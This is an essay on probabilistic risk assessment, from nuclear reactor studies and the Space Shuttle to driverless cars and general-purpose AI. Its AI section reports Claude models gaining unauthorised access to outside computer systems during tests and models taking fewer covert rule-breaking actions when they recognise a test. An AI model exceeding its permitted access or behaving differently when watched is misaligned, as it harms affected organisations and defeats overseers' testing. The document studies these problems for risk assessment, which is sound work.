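A 1957 government study estimated the worst consequences of a reactor accident, but nobody at the time thought the probability could be estimated. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how this changed in 1972, when Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the probability with fault trees, more powerful computers and the growing data on component failures. The official who discussed the plan with Rasmussen was persuaded by it but was also troubled.

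In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) by Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a possible error of a factor of five. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years in total. That many reactor-years without a meltdown can only rule out rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor per year, so the estimated rate was about 200 times lower than experience alone could support.

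The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced the results with great confidence, saying in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After Congress complained, the Commission appointed a seven-member group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included past critics and defenders of the work.

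Lewis and colleagues could not determine whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The study had too little data, used some poor statistics and treated common-cause failures inadequately. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study concluded. Other errors probably made the estimates too high. For example, the study gave no credit for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as workers had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

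The nuclear industry's defenders agreed that the Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the Commission's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the review (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not to estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem unless they had adequate data.

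### Calculated and actual nuclear accidents

By 2012 there was enough operating history for a rough test. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared past accidents with the rates analysts calculate for light-water reactors, the most common type. The calculated rate of core damage was usually between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the calculated rate of large radioactive releases was about ten times lower.

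The world's nuclear plants had run for between 10,000 and 15,000 reactor-years. At the highest of the calculated rates, they should have had about one core-damage accident and 0.1 large releases. They had three core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately. All but Three Mile Island caused a large release.

Sornette and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for broad conclusions. If the true rate of core damage were 1 in 10,000, three or more such accidents would happen by chance in 8 to 19 per cent of histories this long. Two large releases are harder to attribute to chance, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce them in at most about 1 per cent of histories. But Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet graphite design, and the calculated rates are for light-water reactors. Excluding Chernobyl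 leaves one large release, which would happen by chance in about 10 per cent of histories at that rate. The accident record is therefore strong evidence against the lower calculated rates, but only weak evidence against the highest ones.

Fukushima was a common-cause failure, because one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. According to Sornette and colleagues, the models usually treat a single reactor as a closed system, which leaves out events that affect a wide area. The Reactor Safety Study considered tsunamis but judged the risk negligible because designers must allow for the largest waves expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also objects that plant risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows.

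For a larger sample, Sornette and colleagues used 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They compared the losses with a curve calculated in the 1970s for 100 reactors. On that curve, losses above a billion dollars almost disappear. In the actual events, the chance of a loss of at least $S$ followed a power law:

$$P(\text{loss} \ge S) = \frac{C}{S^{0.7}}$$

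where $C$ is a constant. A loss of at least ten times a given size was therefore about a fifth as common. Because the damage grows faster than the frequency falls, the largest accidents dominate the expected loss. If the formula held without any upper limit on damage, the expected loss would be infinite. Events costing more than a billion dollars had happened about 100 times as often as the curve predicted.

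After Chernobyl, the number of events fell from 3.6 to just over two a year, but the mix of small and large losses did not change significantly. Sornette and colleagues conclude that safety improvements had prevented many accidents from starting but had not made the remaining ones less likely to escalate.

Small errors in estimating how accidents escalate can explain much of the gap between the 1970s curve and the actual losses. In a simple model, an accident may continue through a series of steps, with the damage growing at each one. The 1970s curve fits a 90 per cent chance of continuing from one step to the next, with 5 per cent more damage each time. The actual losses fit a 95 per cent chance and 10 per cent more damage. An accident is about 15 times as likely to continue through 50 steps at the higher chance as at the lower one.

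The factor of 100 is much less certain than it looks. The events came from many kinds of nuclear facility around the world, not just the reactors the curve was based on. The losses included lost production and were estimated partly from newspaper reports. Sornette and colleagues call the database a best effort that is not reliable enough for policy recommendations.

A 1990 regulatory study of five American plants gave core-melt estimates close to those of the 1975 study. So the calculation can be repeated with similar results, but both studies could have left out the same things.

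### The Space Shuttle

The judgements that analysts put into a model can vary enormously, even within one organisation. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

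The estimates for the main engines varied just as much. Managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman used the engines' history of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many of the early problems. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess gives a chance of 1 in 500 for each engine on each mission.

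Solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger, also had a long record. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had studied nearly 2,900 of their flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman's appendix gives 1 in 50 as a fairer figure for mature designs and adds that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that with people on board the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

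The Shuttle's final record was two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate. It also fits Paté-Cornell's study of the heat-shield tiles, which implied a total risk of about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The managers' judgement failed more than probabilistic risk assessment did, since NASA had argued for using "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities for manned flight. But a fault tree would have given the same false reassurance if the analysts had entered the managers' numbers.

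### When the ranking is right and the total is wrong

Lewis and colleagues distrusted the Reactor Safety Study's total but thought its method was sound and recommended wider use of the method. If every calculated probability is too low by the same factor, the total is wrong but the risks are still ranked correctly. Engineers can then use the model to decide which weakness to fix first, even if regulators cannot get a reliable accident rate from it.

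The study had done this for one type of reactor and found that a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction, contributed most to the risk of a core melt. The affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The study also found that small leaks of coolant and human error were important sources of risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators and researchers were not giving these enough attention. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a stuck valve, and mistakes by the operators turned the leak into a partial meltdown.

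Engineers can also use a model to compare remedies. In the two-channel example, halving the shared causes roughly halves the chance of losing the shutdown. Adding a third channel reduces that chance by less than 1 per cent if the shared causes disable it too. Reducing shared causes is still the better remedy even if every channel fails ten times as often as the engineers assumed. Simply drawing the tree may reveal that both channels rely on the same power supply.

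Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, rejects this defence. Miller, a British safety engineer, built such models for oil and gas plants before giving them up. The ranking is reliable only if the estimates share the same errors, and Miller argues that different safety measures usually rest on different assumptions. If one risk is estimated at 5, give or take 1, and another at 4, give or take 1, the second may be larger.

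This objection works well against close rankings, but it is weaker when the risks are far apart. If two estimates could each be wrong by a factor of five in opposite directions, their order is secure only when they differ by more than a factor of 25. Real errors can be much larger. Miller describes an exercise in which six consultancies received the same information about one chemical plant, and their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000 for three of its eleven systems. Even after the consultancies brought their assumptions closer together, most of the variation was still around a factor of 100.

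An accident sequence missing from the model affects the total and the ranking differently. If $r_{\text{missing}}$ is the risk from the sequences left out, then

$$r_{\text{true}} = r_{\text{model}} + r_{\text{missing}}$$

so an omission always makes the total too low, unless the model overstates other risks by enough to make up for it. If the modelled failures have a probability of one in a million and the missing ones 1 in 10,000, the true probability is about 100 times the calculated one. More precise data on the modelled failures would not help.

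Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete, but disagreed about how much this mattered. In the three years since the study, no newly recognised accident sequence had doubled the estimated risk. Some of the group concluded that missing sequences would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be confident of this for a machine as complex as a reactor.

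Leaving an accident sequence out of a risk model doesn't change the order of the other risks, but the missing sequence may be the largest risk. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Miller (2022) describes an explosion that killed nobody but destroyed a water-treatment building at a plant handling large amounts of flammable gas and liquid. The risk model had concentrated on the areas with the most equipment and left this building out because it was supposed to contain only water. After a failure in a vessel elsewhere, flammable liquid got into the water system, and a heater ignited the vapour. Miller calls the model a root cause because it had drawn attention to the wrong parts of the plant.

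Engineers can also lower the calculated risk without making a plant safer. Miller reports that some companies replaced bolted pipe joints with welded ones because the models count possible leaks at each bolted joint. But bolted joints make equipment easier to isolate, inspect and maintain, and the models did not include that benefit. Miller concludes that engineers should stop trying to predict the risk of major accidents. The check-valve case is a reason not to stop entirely, but engineers who use a ranking still need to look for hazards outside the model.

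## Can other evidence and gradual release justify confidence?

Engineers know a good deal about a plant before they start it, even if their risk model is incomplete. Developers of a driverless car also know something about it before it reaches the road, which is the best reply to the claim that only hundreds of millions of miles of driving could justify trusting it. Strigini argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so an assessor should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

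An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine that earlier confidence with the driving record, but this requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can defend such a prior in detail. Choosing a curve for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and these can determine the result when the record contains few or no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

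An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues used this method to revisit Kalra and Paddock's mileage question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

The assessor starts by stating some partial beliefs. In the main example, the developers tried to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. The human rate is $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per mile, so the goal is $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. If $X$ is the car's unknown rate, the belief is

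$$P(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta = 0.9$$

The assessor also sets a floor of $10^{-15}$, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Nothing else goes in.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the test has no deaths, this worst prior has two points. It puts 90 per cent of the probability at the goal, the highest rate the belief allows, and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. A car that is barely worse than human drivers is the hardest unsafe car to detect, because it has the best chance of a clean record.

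The last step is an ordinary Bayesian update. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is at least

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right) \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

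That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But an assessor who starts only 10 per cent confident that the developers reached their goal needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, the two methods require the same distance when the assessor starts about 50 per cent confident.

The assessor needs fewer miles because of the prior. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, and an assessor who began at 95 per cent would need none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90 per cent could come from verifying a safety subsystem that is separate from the learned driving software and simple enough to check by conventional methods. The assessor would also consider how often similar systems, verified in the same way, had turned out to be free of dangerous faults. These are sensible sources, but 90 per cent confidence that a car is 100 times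 safer than people is a strong belief, and the example doesn't derive it for any real car.

The method requires far more miles once people have died. At the human benchmark, two deaths would raise this assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 3 billion, compared with 578 million under the bound applied earlier to Waymo's record. The worst prior now puts the assessor's 90 per cent probability at the floor of $10^{-15}$, where even one death would be almost impossible, so each death counts heavily against the car. The assessor stated no belief about cars that are, say, twice as safe as people, and the worst prior gives such cars no probability. An assessor who could defend a belief about that middle range would need fewer miles.

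Assumptions meant to be conservative can also make a system look safer than it is. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound is overoptimistic when reused to calculate the expected failure rate. Poor records cause a similar problem. A log may record that a car's monitoring software made a mistake without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

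The method is practical for modest targets. Suppose the developers of a farm vehicle aim for one failure in 10,000 miles, and the assessor needs to show only one in 1,000. If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the developers met their target, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

### New cities and new software

The same approach can give partial credit for a record from another city or an earlier version of the software. The assessor must also judge the probability $\varphi$ that the car is no more dangerous in the new conditions than in the old ones.

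Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and the company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers in city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, it needs about 19 million miles in B, and if 80 per cent certain, about 170 million.

The last figure is odd, because city A needed only 69 million miles from the start. The difference arises because the assessor's 90 per cent belief about the engineering goal applies only to A, while for B the assessor believes only that the car is probably no worse there. A very long clean record in A can even increase the miles needed in B, because the assessor becomes more inclined to think that the car is nearly perfect in A but not in B.

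*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the thousand winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, and more winter driving would add little.

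These calculations show how much a belief about similarity can add to confidence, but the belief itself still has to be justified. The shares of 14 and 9 per cent support the 90 per cent figure but don't determine it. Boeing and the FAA would presumably have thought it highly probable that the 737 MAX was no worse than earlier 737s.

### Building confidence from early use

A regulator can judge a system's safety for one period at a time instead of for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. A new type of aircraft might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to predict the safety of the 100 million or more flights it may make if it is successful. But at first the authorities need confidence only in the next six months of flying by a small number of aircraft. If those months go well, the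 authorities have more evidence for judging the next six, when the fleet is larger.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this process can give. They start with $P_0$, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, its failure rate $q$ could be anything, so they use whichever value gives the worst result. After $T$ uses without a mishap, the chance of getting through another $kT$ is at least

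$$\min_q \frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{T+kT}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{T}}$$

The table gives the value of $P_0$ an assessor needs beforehand to reach a chosen level of confidence.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | for 90% confidence | for 95% confidence | for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An observer who starts out 82 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults can be 95 per cent confident that it will run for as long again as it already has, compared with 50 per cent under the ignorance prior. But to be 95 per cent confident about a period 100 times as long, the observer has to start at about 95 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior.

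Bishop and colleagues call the period covered at the chosen level of confidence the confidence horizon. It shrinks in calendar time if the fleet grows. When vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so a horizon of $h$ years after $t$ years satisfies $(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2$, which gives

$$h = (\sqrt{k+1}-1)\,t$$

If $k$ is 5, a year without a mishap covers a fleet of constant size for five more years, but a steadily growing fleet for only about 17 months. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years, which would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. When the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period covered falls to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

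This method works best for machines with simple tasks in controlled surroundings, such as a driverless truck in a mine. Bishop and colleagues don't think anyone could claim a substantial probability that an ordinary driverless car has no dangerous faults. For cars, they use the method only as an approximation during early testing, when a very low failure rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero. The method also assumes that conditions stay stable and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Trips by a single test car are not a fair sample of trips across a whole country. One mishap caused by the design removes all the confidence, because it disproves the hypothesis that there were no faults.

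Koopman raised a more fundamental objection in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), arguing that this kind of testing exposes the public to undue risk. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), include the statement "Driver-out 'safety testing' is unsafe". He also argued that releasing software updates in phases creates the same risk.

Bishop and colleagues describe a test fleet that starts with one car and grows to three in the second month and nine in the third, with each car driving 10,000 kilometres a month. The target is at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. If the cars were really 100 times worse than that, the fleet would have about a 12 per cent chance of an accident over the three months, while a fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about 100 accidents every month. Starting small therefore prevents a great deal of harm. But the unsafe cars would still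 have an 88 per cent chance of getting through the three months without an accident, so a clean result is only a weak reason to expand.

Koopman is right that the early miles prove little, and the method of Bishop and colleagues reflects this by making the permitted expansion depend on the prior. They disagree about whether such a prior is good enough to justify putting the public at risk. Koopman proposes expanding use as the safety case improves, rather than as the miles accumulate.

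### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. British nuclear regulators ask for two separate "legs", one showing that the developers worked to a high standard and another with independent checks, including statistical tests.

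For the mine truck, the main claim might be that it will not run anyone over. A hazard analysis lists the ways this could happen, except those nobody thought of. A mathematical proof could show that the braking program orders a stop whenever the laser sensor reports an obstacle within stopping distance. The proof would cover every possible sensor reading, including ones no test would produce, but it would not show whether the sensor can detect a person through thick dust. Tests can measure that, though only for the kinds of dust the testers try. Once the truck is at work, monitoring can reveal near misses and conditions the engineers had not expected, but by then people are working around it.

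A reviewer can use the argument to look for gaps between these pieces, such as a proof that assumes clear air when the system will work in a dusty mine. Doubts about the pieces also add up. If the argument needs four premises and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 4 per cent.

As with Strigini's newly certified airliners, that doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claimed failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per use, held with 99 per cent confidence. If the claim is wrong, the probability could be as high as $10^{-3}$, so the limit on the risk for the next use is only about $10^{-5}$. They recommend preparing a fallback claim that could still hold if the main one fails. For example, engineers might have separate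 evidence that, even if the main claim is wrong, there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure probability is no more than $10^{-5}$. The limit for the next use would then fall to about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly 17 times lower.

Safe use also reduces doubt, but slowly. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in a claim of one accident per 100,000 missions needs 1,000 missions without an accident to believe that the risk is even as low as one per 10,000.

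Zhao and colleagues warn against using a fall in "disengagements", when a human safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, as evidence of safety. Companies testing these cars have recorded how often this happens, and it usually becomes rarer as the software improves. But drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and they may miss real dangers, especially once they trust the car. The latest update may also have made the car worse, which the trend cannot show until something goes wrong.

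### Guards and proofs for AI

Engineers cannot analyze a learned system as thoroughly as they can a simple braking program. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore recommends relying on the learned system as little as possible. It proposes surrounding the system with simpler "guards" that check its behavior and can intervene, and using conventional engineering for the innermost guards wherever possible.

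However, a guard often has to interpret the same surroundings as the AI. A program that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and narrowly defined operating conditions, but a guard can still fail on the same unusual scene as the driving software, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. A guard's success rate also depends on which mistakes it has to catch, so an update to the driving software can make an unchanged guard less effective.

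Lee and colleagues add that the company running an AI system may not control its updates, because an outside supplier can change the model without notice. A safety case written for the old model may then no longer apply, so they propose continually revising the case with results from tests and monitoring.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want stronger guarantees for AI that controls machines such as cars and robots. They think that proving such a system safe in every possible situation is impractical, and that simulated tests alone can seriously underestimate the risk. They propose proving instead that the overall failure rate is below a threshold $\tau$, and then lowering the threshold as the system improves. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the system fails in scenario $x$ and 0 when it doesn't, the aim is to prove

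$$E_{x \sim P}[f(x)] < \tau$$

The guarantee assumes that $P$ describes how often each scenario occurs in the real world, but in practice engineers have to use a model of those frequencies. If a share $\delta$ of the model's probability would have to move to other scenarios to match reality, the real failure rate could be as high as $\tau + \delta$. Suppose engineers prove a failure rate below one in a million, but one real scenario in 1,000 is of a kind that their model leaves out. The real rate could then be slightly above 1 in 1,000. Engineers can still use the proof to identify which assumption to check.

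Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes a method that would calculate a bound on the chance of harm while the system is running and block an action if that chance might be too high. The method searches for a cautious but plausible hypothesis about the world instead of trusting the most likely one, which is similar to conservative Bayesian inference. The bound holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered, and the researchers say that open problems remain before the method could work as a practical safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby call the related proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

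### Early deployment and who bears the risk

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra, who had also worked on the mileage study, and David Groves. In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators delay sales until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran.

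The model assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when sales begin. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell, before widespread use, whether a car had reached that threshold. Demonstrating an improvement this small takes billions of miles, so a regulator who followed this advice would rely almost entirely on a prior. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any delay. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and said that this did not influence the work.

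An earlier commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), considered going further and allowing cars that were not quite as safe as human drivers. There would be more crashes at first, but developers might improve the cars fast enough to save more lives overall. The initial harm could be small by comparison. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, cars 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers would cause about two extra deaths per billion miles.

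Those two people would not benefit from better cars in 2050, and they might never have agreed to take part. Unlike passengers, who can take an ordinary taxi, pedestrians cannot choose which cars come down the street. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* treats informed consent and the acceptance of risk as primary questions, and proposes that developers justify their ethical choices in an assurance case, just as they justify their engineering. Koopman and Widen also want more than a lower net risk. Among other things, they require that the computer not drive negligently and that developers address fairness.

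The objection is strongest against cars that are probably worse than human drivers. If the cars are 10 per cent safer from the start, present road users also gain on average, although some may face more risk than before. The ethical dispute therefore depends partly on how good the evidence is before release. A regulator can also reduce the risk to present road users by first allowing only a small fleet on slower streets and stopping it if early results are bad. RAND's two scenarios compare selling the cars to everyone with waiting twenty years. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between introducing cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

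## Can the risks of general-purpose AI be given probabilities?

A regulator can keep a driverless car on slower streets and count the miles it drives. It is much harder to limit or count the use of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. People use the same model to write poems, check contracts and work for hours on a company's computers, and its developer can't list in advance everything they will ask it to do.

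### Why the estimate is harder than for a car

A failure rate needs a unit of exposure, such as a message, a conversation, a task or an hour of work. Nobody has agreed on a unit for AI, and the choice can change the rate enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

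Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The smaller group contained only hacking tests in which Anthropic believed the models could have reached the internet, while the larger one included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, whose models come with safeguards that these tests left out.

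Whatever the unit, the record has little time to grow, because developers release new models every few months. People also adapt to the model, whereas road conditions don't adapt to a car. If a model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can reword it and tell others what worked.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware that they were in a test, and more when they were less aware. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 real tasks, but in only 1 in 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of

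$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

which is about a ninth of the real rate. More tests would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern in March about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its own limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

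Developers can still predict common failures fairly well. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a method for simulating a model's deployment before release. The method's predictions of how often particular behaviors would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But it could not measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If people sent a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

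### Risk assessment in broad bands

For rarer and more serious harms, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use a method that nuclear engineers relied on before any meltdowns had occurred. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in a way that nobody included in the analysis, such as meeting its stated goal in a way its designers never intended. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

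Assessors of general-purpose AI start with the system's capabilities, its knowledge, and the tools and access people have given it, and ask what hazards each could create. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in the wider society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For example, if the hazard is that an AI system reads confidential files without permission, the assessors list the possible ways in, and tests show which of them the system can use. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, which might each cover a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

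Broad bands reflect assessors' uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors combine the bands. If a harm has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected loss is anywhere from 1 to 100 deaths a year. Adding up twenty such harms doesn't reduce the uncertainty if the assessors made the same mistake in estimating all of them.

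The numbers come from the assessors' judgement, informed by tests and reference examples. Wisakanto and colleagues list three advances in their method, in finding hazards, modelling the paths to harm and handling uncertainty. They do not list a comparison of earlier estimates with later events. Such a comparison could not yet show much about the catastrophes that worry them most, because none has happened. The written assumptions are easier to check. For instance, if a developer gives a model access to email, a reviewer can look for every estimate based on the assumption that the model had no such access.

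### From a hacking score to a loss

Developers usually publish scores for what a model can do, such as the share of hacking exercises it solves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capabilities are a source of risk, but that a score for them does not measure harm. The researchers, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, want assessors to build a scenario that leads from the hazard to the harm and estimate the likelihood and damage along the way, using the capability score as only one of the inputs.

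A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year. They get into the network 30 per cent of the time, spread through it unnoticed in 20 per cent of those cases, and manage to lock the files in half of the cases that remain. If the average damage is \$1 million, the expected loss per year is

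$$100 \times 20 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$60\text{ million}$$

Then a new AI model helps the gangs write more convincing emails. Each gang now attacks 30 companies a year and gets in 45 per cent of the time. The expected loss rises to \$135 million, so the model adds \$75 million a year.

Police and insurance records could supply rough figures for the attacks and the damage, although victims don't report everything. Tests can show how well the model writes emails. But the rise from 30 to 45 per cent can't be worked out from a test score, so that number has to come from experts or from an experiment with real people. If the experts think that the number of attacks and the chance of getting in could each stay the same or double, the expected loss could be anything from \$60 million to \$240 million, of which the model might add between nothing and \$180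 million.

Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to leave out how the steps depend on each other. In this example, the 20 per cent has to be the chance of going unnoticed *given* that the gang got in, but an analyst might use the average for all companies instead. Suppose half the companies have poor defences, where gangs get in 50 per cent of the time and would go unnoticed 35 per cent of the time. At the other companies the figures are 10 and 5 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 20 per cent, but the gangs mostly get into the companies where they are also more likely to go unnoticed. This makes the expected loss before the AI model \$90 million, 50 per cent more than in the first calculation.

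Companies could also use the same AI model to watch their networks. If that halved the chance that an intruder goes unnoticed, the expected loss would fall from \$135 million to about \$68 million, little more than before the model existed. Very rare attacks could matter more than such changes. If 1 in 1,000 successful attacks caused \$1 billion of damage, the \$135 million would roughly double. With 135 successful attacks a year, there would be about an even chance of no such disaster in the first five years.

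An assessor could test part of this model after a year by comparing the predicted number of attacks with the actual number, but it would be hard to tell how many attacks would have happened without the AI. Touzet and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish a validated link between laboratory scores and real-world risk. They also found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

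### A multiplier for people and organisations

Pilots did not respond to the 737 MAX's warnings as Boeing had assumed, and operators may also respond unexpectedly to advice from an AI system. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that the standard risk formula has no term for how well people, technology and organisations work together. They add one, called socio-technical alignment or STA, to Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences:

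$$R = STA \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i \rangle\}$$

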